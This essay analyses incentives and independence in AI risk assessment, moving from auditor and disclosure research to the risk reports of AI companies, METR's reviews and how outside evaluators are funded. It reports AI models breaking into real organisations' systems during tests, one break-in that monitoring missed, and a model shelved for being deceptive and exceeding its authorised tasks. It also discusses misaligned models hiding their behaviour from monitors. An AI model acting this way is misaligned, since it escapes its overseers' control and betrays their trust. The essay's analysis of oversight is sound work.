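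The groups disagreed mostly about the longer term and how the world works. The sceptics thought that drastic change usually takes longer than people expect and that humanity would adapt, while the concerned group thought AI systems more capable than people could arrive fairly soon and be hard to control. The groups were much closer on the chance of a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years, which the sceptics put at 30% and the concerned group at 40%.

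The cruxes are due to resolve by 2030, but some forecasts from the 2022 tournament can already be checked. In 2025 the institute reported that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and the experts 24.6%. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The median superforecaster had expected this in 2035, and the median expert in 2030.

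This is evidence against the sceptics' view of how fast AI would develop, but it is weaker evidence about extinction, which also depends on what the systems do and how people respond. The institute found no clear link between forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so their scores couldn't show which group's forecasts for 2100 to trust.

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025), the journal version of the collaboration, is framed as an exploration of the method's limits. The participants didn't reach agreement, but they identified what they disagreed about, which Team B and its opponents never managed to do on Soviet objectives.

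### The arithmetic of two teams

How much a rival team helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the original team. Suppose that each of two teams misses 20% of real dangers. If their errors are independent, both miss the same danger 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the figure is three times as high:

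P(both miss) = 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.04 + 0.08 = 12%

A second team also creates more false alarms if an alarm from either team counts. If each team raises a false alarm on 10% of safe models and their errors are independent, at least one team will raise a false alarm on 1 − 0.9² = 19% of safe models. The table also shows the results when both teams must agree before an alarm counts.

| Arrangement | Dangers missed | False alarms |
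|---|---|---|
| One team | 20% | 10% |
| Either alarm counts, independent errors | 4% | 19% |
| Either alarm counts, correlation 0.5 | 12% | 14.5% |
| Both alarms needed, independent errors | 36% | 1% |
| Both alarms needed, correlation 0.5 | 28% | 5.5% |

Adding a second team doesn't automatically reduce both missed dangers and false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and one team would catch 80 of them but wrongly flag 90 safe models. With a second, equally accurate team working independently, and an alarm from either team counting, the two would catch 96 dangerous models but wrongly flag 171 safe ones, which is about five extra false alarms for each extra danger caught. Someone has to decide which error is worse, and that is partly a policy decision.

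Sharing data makes errors more correlated because a fault in the data misleads everyone who uses it, as Curveball's reports did. Two outside evaluators who test an AI model through the same limited interface could both miss a dangerous ability that the interface hides. Suppose the interface hides 10% of dangerous abilities, and each evaluator independently misses a ninth of the rest. Each evaluator then misses 20% overall, and both miss the same ability about 11% of the time, compared with 4% if all their misses were independent.

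People with the same training also tend to make the same assumptions and overlook the same explanations. Dhami and colleagues describe a small experiment in which groups whose members held similar beliefs showed more bias towards an initially favoured explanation. A shared funder can bias both teams in the same direction if both hope to be hired again.

Adding more teams doesn't remove the errors they share. If n equally good assessors average their numerical estimates, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, the result is as accurate as the average from n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent assessors. With a correlation of 0.5, ten assessors are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and a group of any size is equivalent to fewer than two. A panel of 40 experts who all rely on the same few company reports may therefore know much less than its size suggests.

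### From the laboratory to expert bodies

Some of these findings should carry over to expert bodies fairly well. The arithmetic applies to any assessors whose error rates and correlations are known, though in practice people can only guess at these values. Many experiments have found that groups fail to share what only one member knows, and people in real organisations have extra reasons to withhold information, such as secrecy and rivalry.

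The benefits of disagreement seen in the experiments are hard to generalise, because the participants were strangers who discussed invented problems for an hour or two, and their careers didn't depend on the answer. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) pooled earlier studies of working teams and found that teams with more conflict about their work tended to perform worse. They note that mild conflict can still be useful because it makes people confront problems and consider other views.

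Rice Business describes similar results for senior managers. More disagreement about strategy was associated with worse decisions and weaker company performance. The researchers think that managers who leave a meeting feeling they have had a fight stop listening to the other side. Poor performance may also cause some of the disagreement, since managers have more to argue about when their company is failing.

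Expert bodies are probably more like these managers than the strangers in the experiments, because their members also have reputations to protect and must keep working together. The study of 201 employees and managers shows that real disagreement can help experienced people too, but its participants worked in temporary groups of three.

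## Does it matter who chooses and pays the assessor?

The best evidence comes from a two-year experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors at about half of 473 factories. False reports fell by about 80%, and the dirtiest factories reduced their pollution.

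### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its dirtier factories to submit a yearly audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the factory and the state regulator. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose its licence for a false report. But factories paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. Many auditors presumably skipped measurements and made up the numbers. The regulator thought the reports so unreliable that it barely reviewed them.

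At the randomly chosen factories, the researchers made four changes:

- they assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that one;
- they paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit;
- they sent engineers from technical colleges, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the readings;
- in the second year, they paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

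Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated some of the readings at the other factories, which had kept the old system. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 7% of these factories as over the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% over it. Auditors had put 73% of the factories just under the limit, while the engineers put 19% there. Some factories were much cleaner than their auditors said, probably because inventing a reading just under the limit was cheaper than measuring a very low one.

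Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a factory was within the limits. The reform cut this by 23 percentage points. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at factories under the new system. So the reform changed how the same firms behaved, and didn't just attract more honest ones.

Average pollution at the reformed factories fell by 0.21 standard deviations, but the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The improvement came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate report. In more than 70% of cases where the regulator found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the factory or ordered its power cut off. It was much more lenient with smaller violations.

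The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so they could estimate a separate effect only for the accuracy bonus. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonuses began, which suggests that they helped, though something else could have changed at the same time.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes reinforce one another. A simple model shows how this could work. An auditor who cares only about money will report honestly if:

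chance of detection × value of licence > cost of measuring + chance of losing client × value of client

Suppose measuring pollution costs an auditor 20, an honest report of high pollution has a 50% chance of losing a client worth 60, and a false report has a 2% chance of losing a licence worth 500. On average, honesty then costs 20 + 30 = 50, and lying costs 10. Random assignment alone removes the risk of losing the client, but the auditor still lies because honesty costs 20. Re-checks alone, if they raise the chance of detection to 8%, increase the cost of lying to 40, but honesty still costs 50. With both changes, honesty costs 20 and lying costs 40, so the auditor tells the truth. If the real numbers are similar, copying only one part of the reform could achieve nothing.

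### Drug trials and bond ratings

The evidence from medicine is plentiful but weaker, because nobody assigns sponsors to drug trials at random. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored trials with other trials. Sponsored trials were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

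The conclusions of sponsored trials agreed with their own results less often than those of other trials did, and better products can't explain that. Better products might explain, without any bias, why sponsored trials had more good results, since manufacturers might sponsor trials of their most promising products. Standard checks for poor methods didn't explain the difference between sponsored and other trials. Sponsored trials did as well as others on most of these checks, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). Much of the bias may come from choices that the checks don't cover, such as which rival drug to test against.

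Adding another funder may help a little. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of prominent trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. Hansen, Lundh and colleagues (2019), in *Financial conflicts of interest in systematic reviews*, were uncertain whether reviewers' financial interests were also associated with the results of systematic reviews, which assess other people's trials.

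Bond ratings, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay, offer a cleaner comparison. The rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its ratings until 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's had done since 1970. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

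This is good evidence that payment affected the ratings, but it doesn't show which ratings were more accurate, since S&P might have been too harsh before. The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, argues that charging issuers produces less biased ratings than the alternatives. It points out that even the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis defaulted less often if they had higher ratings. But an agency can rank securities correctly and still rate all of them too highly. An AI evaluator could likewise correctly identify the safer of two models and still misjudge whether either is safe enough to release.

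### When advisers disclose a conflict

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosing a conflict of interest can make matters worse. Disclosure is easier than removing the conflict, and in principle it lets readers correct for the bias.

In their experiment, which Cain describes in a doctoral dissertation, 147 students acted as advisers or guessers. Guessers estimated the value of jars of coins they saw only briefly from a distance, and earned more for accuracy. Advisers examined the jars closely and suggested a value. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

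| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average guess | Average error of guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate guess | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
| High guess, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
| High guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

When advisers disclosed their incentive, their advice was $4.00 higher, but guessers subtracted only about $2.70 more from it. Guessers therefore made larger errors and earned less. (Their average guess came out almost exactly right, but only because people tended to undervalue the jars and the inflated advice happened to offset this.)

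A second experiment avoided that problem. It had 261 participants, and the guessers estimated house prices. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that guessers again earned less when advisers disclosed the conflict. A later replication confirmed that disclosure made advisers more biased, but found little clear effect on the guesses.

Advisers may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they say. They may also feel less guilty once they have given a warning. In a follow-up study, people thought giving misleading advice was less unethical after a disclosure.

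People have trouble ignoring a number after seeing it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students questions such as the size of the US population, after showing them a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some students read that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up or down. The warning made no significant difference. A published probability of an AI catastrophe could influence readers in the same way, even if they know who paid for it.

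Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between two lotteries, one worth more than twice as much as the other. When an adviser who would profit from the worse lottery recommended it, 52% of people took the advice, but 81% did when the adviser disclosed this interest. They trusted the advice less, but felt uncomfortable rejecting it, apparently because that would imply the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when someone else disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private. People reading an AI company's report at home wouldn't feel much of this pressure, but an official who works with the same evaluator every week might.

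Disclosure worked better in later experiments. Christopher Koch and Carsten Schmidt found that it reduced bias when listeners got feedback and advisers could build a reputation. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang found that it also reduced bias when listeners could punish bad advisers. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure typically made professional financial and medical advisers less biased, probably because it reminded them to put clients first.

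Cain and Banker (2020) reply in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that these experiments made it unrealistically clear when an adviser was lying. For example, some advisers suggested values outside the range they knew to be possible. In real life, biased advice is usually plausible, and the adviser often believes it. This objection applies strongly to AI risk, where an estimate of 1% can be as defensible as one of 5%.

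Disclosure may still be useful for its effect on assessors. Research on health and safety warnings has found that when disclosure works, it is usually because the people who must disclose change their behaviour. If assessors had to publish every tie to an AI company, they might avoid some of those ties.

### Who could pay for AI evaluation?

Every way of funding outside evaluators leaves them with some interest that could bias their assessments. The directions of bias below are inferences from those interests, since nobody has repeated the Gujarat experiment with AI companies.

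| Source of support | Interest that remains | Likely effect on risk estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Payment by the AI company | Winning the next contract | Too low |
| Free access to the company's models | Keeping that access | Too low |
| Donors who own AI shares | Protecting the shares' value | Usually too low |
| Donors who believe AI is dangerous | Showing that the cause deserves money | Too high |
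| Government grants | Pleasing the current government | Depends on its policy |
| Insurers | Profitable premiums and limited payouts | Mixed for ordinary harms, too low for catastrophes |
| Pooled levy on AI companies | Keeping the fund's contributors happy | Somewhat too low |

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would bar evaluators from accepting payment that depends on their findings or doing other significant business with the companies they evaluate. The second rule addresses a well-known problem in accounting. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. But a flat fee doesn't remove the hope of being hired again. Because there are only a few frontier AI companies, an evaluator that loses one customer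 may lose much of its income.

An evaluator that also sells other products can have the opposite interest. Apollo Research (2026), for example, sells tools for monitoring AI agents, and customers have more reason to buy those tools if they think agents are dangerous.

Giving evaluators free access to a model does not stop them from depending on the company. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI tells companies whose models could pose "systemic risks" to let outside evaluators test them at no charge. The evaluators still need money for salaries, and if the company chooses who gets access, they have a reason to please it. Bak-Coleman argues that the Forum's independence standard, AEF-1, cannot fix this.

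Philanthropic funding avoids direct payment by AI companies, but donors have interests too. Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic, alleges that the evaluator METR depends on a foundation with more than $7 billion in Anthropic shares. Such a donor would lose money if an evaluator's findings badly damaged Anthropic, but could gain from findings that damaged its competitors or from frightening claims about how powerful Anthropic's models are. Bass makes this last argument too, accusing the same network of funders of promoting alarm about AI.

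Donors who believe AI is dangerous can bias research without asking for a particular result, by funding people who already share their concern and who then choose which dangers to look for. Bak-Coleman (2026) writes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the Forum's twelve member organisations belong to a network that grew on money from effective altruists. A donor who is worried about AI and also owns shares in one company has conflicting interests, but they wouldn't necessarily cancel out. An evaluator funded by that donor might be too alarmed about AI in general and too easy on that company.

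Government grants make evaluators less dependent on companies and donors. But a government trying to attract AI investment may prefer reassuring findings, while a security agency seeking a larger budget may prefer alarming ones. Grants that last several years and don't need a minister's approval to continue would weaken both pressures.

AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes requiring AI companies to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money, which is a better incentive than an auditor has. It would like a high estimate when setting the premium, though competition for customers pushes the other way. The harder problem is that an insurer doesn't pay for damage above the policy's limit. Suppose the limit is $1 billion:

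| Accident | Chance per year | Damage | Expected damage | Insurer's expected payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 1% | $2 billion | $20 million | $10 million |
| Catastrophic | 0.1% | $1 trillion | $1 billion | $1 million |

The catastrophe has 50 times the expected damage, but the insurer has ten times as much money at stake in the smaller accident.

### Proposals for pooled funding

The idea closest to the Gujarat reform is a common fund that pays assessors on the companies' behalf. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggest that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated this contribution at $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them between companies. Assessors would also have a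 protected way to report interference.

Some companies say they support making evaluators more independent. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic published a policy framework calling for licensed evaluators, pooled funding and safeguards against companies shopping for a lenient evaluator. *Frontier AI Auditing* also urges work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

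The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment and software, but would allow only neutral, non-industry money to pay for deciding what "safe" means. This restriction addresses a problem that a pooled fund could leave in place, because an honest evaluator can still reach a misleading verdict by applying a standard that the companies helped write.

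A pooled fund would have interests of its own. If contributions were voluntary, companies could leave after a harsh report, so a compulsory levy would be safer. Under Koivula and Tlaie's formula, the fund's income would also fall if its findings led companies to build less. The fund's managers would now choose the evaluators, who would still want to please whoever chose them. Assigning evaluators at random from a qualified list would reduce that pressure, as long as the managers couldn't remove people from the list for unwelcome findings.

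Rotation also has a drawback, because a new auditor may need time to learn a client's books. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year in such cases. AI evaluators face the same problem when they have to learn a company's internal systems.

Koivula and Tlaie's plan doesn't include the random re-checks or accuracy bonuses used in Gujarat. A fund could add them by paying a second evaluator to repeat a fifth of the tests, chosen at random. This would work well for testing, for example, whether a model can break into a particular computer system, provided the second evaluator had enough access to notice what the first one missed. It wouldn't work for an estimated 2% chance of catastrophe, because there is no known true value to compare the estimate with.

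## Can an AI company assess the risk of its own models?

Gujarat required its factories to hire outside auditors to measure their emissions, whereas a frontier AI company writes and runs its own tests, decides what counts as failing, and then decides whether to sell the product. But the company knows far more about its models than any outsider, so an assessment made without it would probably be less well informed.

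### From test results to a release

A company's assessment usually begins with evaluations of what a model can do. The company compares the results with thresholds, the levels of ability at which its own written policy calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's policy is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's "critical" threshold for hacking covers models that can find and exploit unknown security flaws without human help, according to Fortune (2026). In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that a new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules.

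The company then adds safeguards. OpenAI isolated Astra more strictly, monitored its actions and written reasoning, and introduced an alignment evaluation that can stop employees from using a model. (A model is misaligned if it pursues something its developers did not intend.) A check before internal use matters because a company may use a model for its own research long before releasing it, or without ever releasing it.

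Finally, someone judges how much risk remains and decides what to do. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a group of internal safety leaders makes a recommendation, which senior management can accept or reject. A board committee oversees them, and OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a release. Anthropic's 2024 policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer", who had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that has no financial interest in the company and chooses some of its directors. So at both companies safety staff could advise against a release, but people who also ran the business made the decision.

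### Reasons to understate and overstate

Extra testing delays sales and gives rivals time to catch up. Anthropic sold shares to the public in the autumn of 2026, and a frightening risk report could have lowered their price. Plaintiffs can quote a company's admission of danger in court. But the law discourages false reassurance too. SB 53, a California law from 2025, bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and investors can sue if a company leaves a danger out of its share prospectus.

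A company can also gain from looking dangerous. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after warning about its hacking ability. In Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calls the model a "generational leap" and suggests that people may come to see it as the arrival of artificial general intelligence. A customer could reasonably read the hacking warning as support for that claim. Safety staff may also have reasons to overstate a danger. Many took the job because they think AI is dangerous, which makes them more likely to believe weak evidence of danger, and an alarming result makes their team more important.

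A company wants its model to look both powerful and harmless, so readers should check high ability scores for exaggeration and low estimates of the remaining risk for understatement.

### Anthropic's August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, is 186 pages long and covers the company's models as of 15 July. It deals with misaligned models that cause harm, AI that speeds up AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic kept the most capable model, which it called "Model 2", for internal use.

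Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low". The argument divides misalignment into the kind that Anthropic knows about, unknown misalignment that shows up in most situations, and unknown misalignment that shows up only in particular ones. For each kind:

risk = chance that it exists × harm it would cause × share of the harm that safeguards don't prevent

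Nobody can measure most of these quantities, so Anthropic made a qualitative argument for each. Its first claim was that the models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they are doing, and it acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if this one did.

Shared assumptions of this kind can make a risk much larger than it looks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe requires three safeguards to fail, and that each has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all three fail 0.1% of the time. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the model is good at hiding, in which case each safeguard fails half the time:

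P(all three fail) = 0.05 × 0.5³ + 0.95 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.7%

The risk is about seven times as high, almost entirely because of the 5% chance that the first claim is wrong.

In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds a simpler problem. Anthropic wrote that its claims implied a "very low" risk and that it had chosen "low" out of caution. But one of those claims was that the risk from models deliberately made misaligned was "low", so the total risk couldn't have been lower than that.

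Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic would notice a misbehaving model. The company had run about 141,000 tests in which Claude, its model, could have reached the internet by mistake. In three cases Claude broke into real organisations' systems, and Anthropic found out only when it searched its records after OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. That search was an honest attempt by people with full access, but it missed a fourth break-in. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff discovered it while collecting transcripts to show METR for an outside review. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

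### METR's reviews

METR reviewed two sections of the August report and one section of the February report. Each time, it accepted the company's overall rating but criticized how the company had supported or described it.

| Section reviewed | Anthropic's rating | METR on the rating | METR's main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-driven research, February | Very low | Agreed | Evidence in the report was inadequate |
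| Misalignment, August | Low | Agreed, as a best guess | Methods might not detect a higher risk |
| AI-driven research, August | Low | Agreed | Models may already have crossed a threshold |

In February, Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public sign that the model had automated a whole field of research.

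The misalignment review was more critical. Jurkovic and colleagues, writing for METR, thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the report's methods would have revealed a higher risk.

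That last doubt removes most of the value of a reassuring result. If a method rates 90% of safe models "low risk" but also 80% of dangerous ones, a "low risk" rating should lower a reader's estimate of danger only from 10% to about 9%. METR's agreement will also soon be out of date, because limited ability will no longer be a reason for reassurance once a more capable model arrives.

### Not yet twice as fast

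AI that speeds up AI research is a danger because models could improve faster than people can make them safe. Anthropic's policy has an early-warning threshold for this. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes it, the threshold has two conditions:

- progress is, or soon will be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research;
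- AI is a plausible cause of the increase, rather than more computing power or other inputs.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public report with a private version that METR read. In the public report, Anthropic described a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

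The public sentence accurately reported Anthropic's best guess but left out the uncertainty. Suppose the best estimate is 1.9, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between about 1.3 and 2.8. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is a 43% chance that the true factor is above 2. Anthropic's suspicion that its estimate was too high would reduce this somewhat. Even so, "not yet" sounds more certain than such a close estimate justifies. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported to investors that the company believed research was not yet moving twice as fast.

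The CIA made a similar change in 2002, when it dropped "we judge that" from its public paper on Iraq, making a danger look more certain. The omission here instead made a warning sign look more distant.

METR concluded that the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, went further in November. Drawing on METR's separate study of Anthropic's pace in October, she wrote that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already. By then Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Its research had probably sped up since July, so that statement doesn't show that the August wording was wrong. But a company has a stronger legal reason to mention bad news in a share prospectus.

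The withheld material on misalignment also included examples that led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So on both subjects, the public version was more reassuring than the private one. Anthropic may not have intended this. A company that hides details to stop rivals from copying its methods will tend to hide the best evidence of rapid progress, which is also evidence of risk.

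### Does Anthropic use fear to shape the rules?

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape rules to serve their own interests. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". On this view, the company exaggerates dangers so that governments will impose rules that only rich companies can afford. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that start-ups were among its most important customers, and that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue.

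A year later Anthropic faced nearly the opposite complaint. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a dispute over a bill that the company had drafted for Congress. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, objected that the bill would override parts of state law and make it extremely hard for the government to block a dangerous model. He also criticised a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that Claude's break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the tests, a statement the company later retracted.

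Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the bill and the letter better, but listed decisions that had cost the company money. It had delayed a model called Mythos, built aggressive filters against biological misuse, refused to sell to companies based in China and supported export controls. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

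If Anthropic were exaggerating danger for political gain, it should sound more alarmed in public than in private. In the August report, it sounded less alarmed in public. This is fairly good evidence against Sacks's accusation, though it comes from one report and the two subjects on which METR compared the versions.

The content of the laws is harder to interpret. Exempting small companies removes one way for Anthropic to benefit, but its main competitors are large, and it could still gain from a law that required them to do what it already does. The draft bill doesn't clearly fit either motive, because its rules were light, whereas a company trying to shut out competitors would probably ask for heavy ones, and a company that sincerely feared its own models would presumably want the government to be able to stop them. Perhaps Anthropic believes its warnings but trusts itself more than it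 trusts regulators. An ordinary commercial interest in replacing differing state laws with a milder federal one would also explain the bill.

A company may profit from an accurate warning about its models, so evidence about its motives can't settle whether the warning is true. An outsider still has to examine the evidence for the danger itself.

### Findings that cost the company

The best evidence that companies sometimes assess themselves honestly comes from findings they would rather not have made. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks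 it was authorised to do.

OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and held back some larger runs for longer while it tightened security. Anthropic disclosed in the August report that its filters against biological-weapons requests had not run on conversations with contractors for eleven months. These conversations numbered 133 million, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Most press coverage led with the misalignment rating instead.

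These findings aren't equally informative. A warning about a model's hacking ability can also serve as advertising. The shelving and the filter disclosure are hard to explain as publicity, because few customers want a model that deceives them or a company that forgets to turn on its filters.

They are weaker evidence against deflation. After the Hugging Face incident, another one could have hurt OpenAI more than a delay would, so even an executive who cared only about profit might have shelved the model. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. Even a company with lenient standards will stop its worst models.

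How often a company stops a model is more informative than whether it has ever done so. Suppose a neutral assessor would block 17% of models and a deflating one only 5%. The chance of seeing exactly one blocked model in ten is then:

neutral: 10 × 0.17 × 0.83⁹ ≈ 32%

deflating: 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 32%

If an assessor blocks one model out of ten, that doesn't help to show whether the assessor is neutral. Blocking three out of ten would favour neutrality by about 15 to 1. Outsiders rarely know how many models a company has tested internally, so they can't work out the share that were blocked from a few publicised cases.

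### Checks inside the company

One remedy is to have the safety team report to the board, so that the executive in charge of a launch doesn't control the team's budget and promotions. This works only if the board acts on the team's findings, and directors also have to consider shareholders. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is further from the business, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not used its power to request an outside review of the August report.

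Internal auditors can examine material too sensitive to show outsiders. For a pilot risk report in 2025, Anthropic gave the unredacted text to an internal Stress-Testing Team and to METR, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. A reviewer with that job could have compared the two statements about research speed and asked Anthropic to put the doubt back into the public statement. But internal auditors still work for the company and may own its shares. They also need claims precise enough to check, and Cotra argues AI companies don't usually make such claims.

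Anthropic also asked Claude to review the misalignment assessment and published the result. Claude raised the sensible concern that training might have made the models look better on the tests than they really were. But if Claude were misaligned and good at hiding it, its review would be worth very little.

Setting thresholds in advance should stop a company from deciding what counts as dangerous after it has seen the score, but in practice companies revise their thresholds. Anthropic rewrote two of its thresholds between the February and August reports. The threshold for new biological weapons now depends only on whether a model could substitute for scarce human experts, and Mowshowitz worries that this ignores other ways a model could help. In the third version of its policy, Anthropic also dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable.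 In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

Amodei defends Anthropic's changes as necessary flexibility, and his argument has some merit because the first thresholds were guesses about models that nobody had built. Mowshowitz wants companies to keep to their thresholds even when a particular result seems harmless, but he agrees that a company unable to relax a rule would never adopt a strict one.

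The timing of a change can still raise suspicion. Anthropic's current policy took effect in July 2026, the month in which the August report's coverage ended. By then, the estimate of research speed was already close to the threshold. Mowshowitz found the threshold's new wording harder to follow but acceptable, and no public evidence shows that Anthropic changed the wording to avoid crossing the threshold. The company could have removed the suspicion by reporting its models' results under both the old and new wording.

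## How independent are outside evaluators of AI companies?

An outside evaluator doesn't work for the executives who want to launch a model, but usually needs their permission to examine it. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting a few evaluators work inside the companies, with access to some internal systems and staff. These evaluators can learn far more than earlier testers could, but the companies still control much of what the evaluators see and publish.

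### From short tests to embedded evaluators

Most earlier outside testing was brief. Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released, METR (2026) had ten business days to test it through an external interface. METR worked unpaid and drafted a summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on its own earlier research and on information from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

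*Frontier AI Auditing* reports that outsiders rarely got access to a model more than a few weeks before launch. OpenAI says it has given outside testers early versions of its models since GPT-4, and that GPT-5's testers looked at areas including deception, hacking and planning laboratory work. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI companies, described outside assessments as a way to confirm and supplement what the companies' own teams had found.

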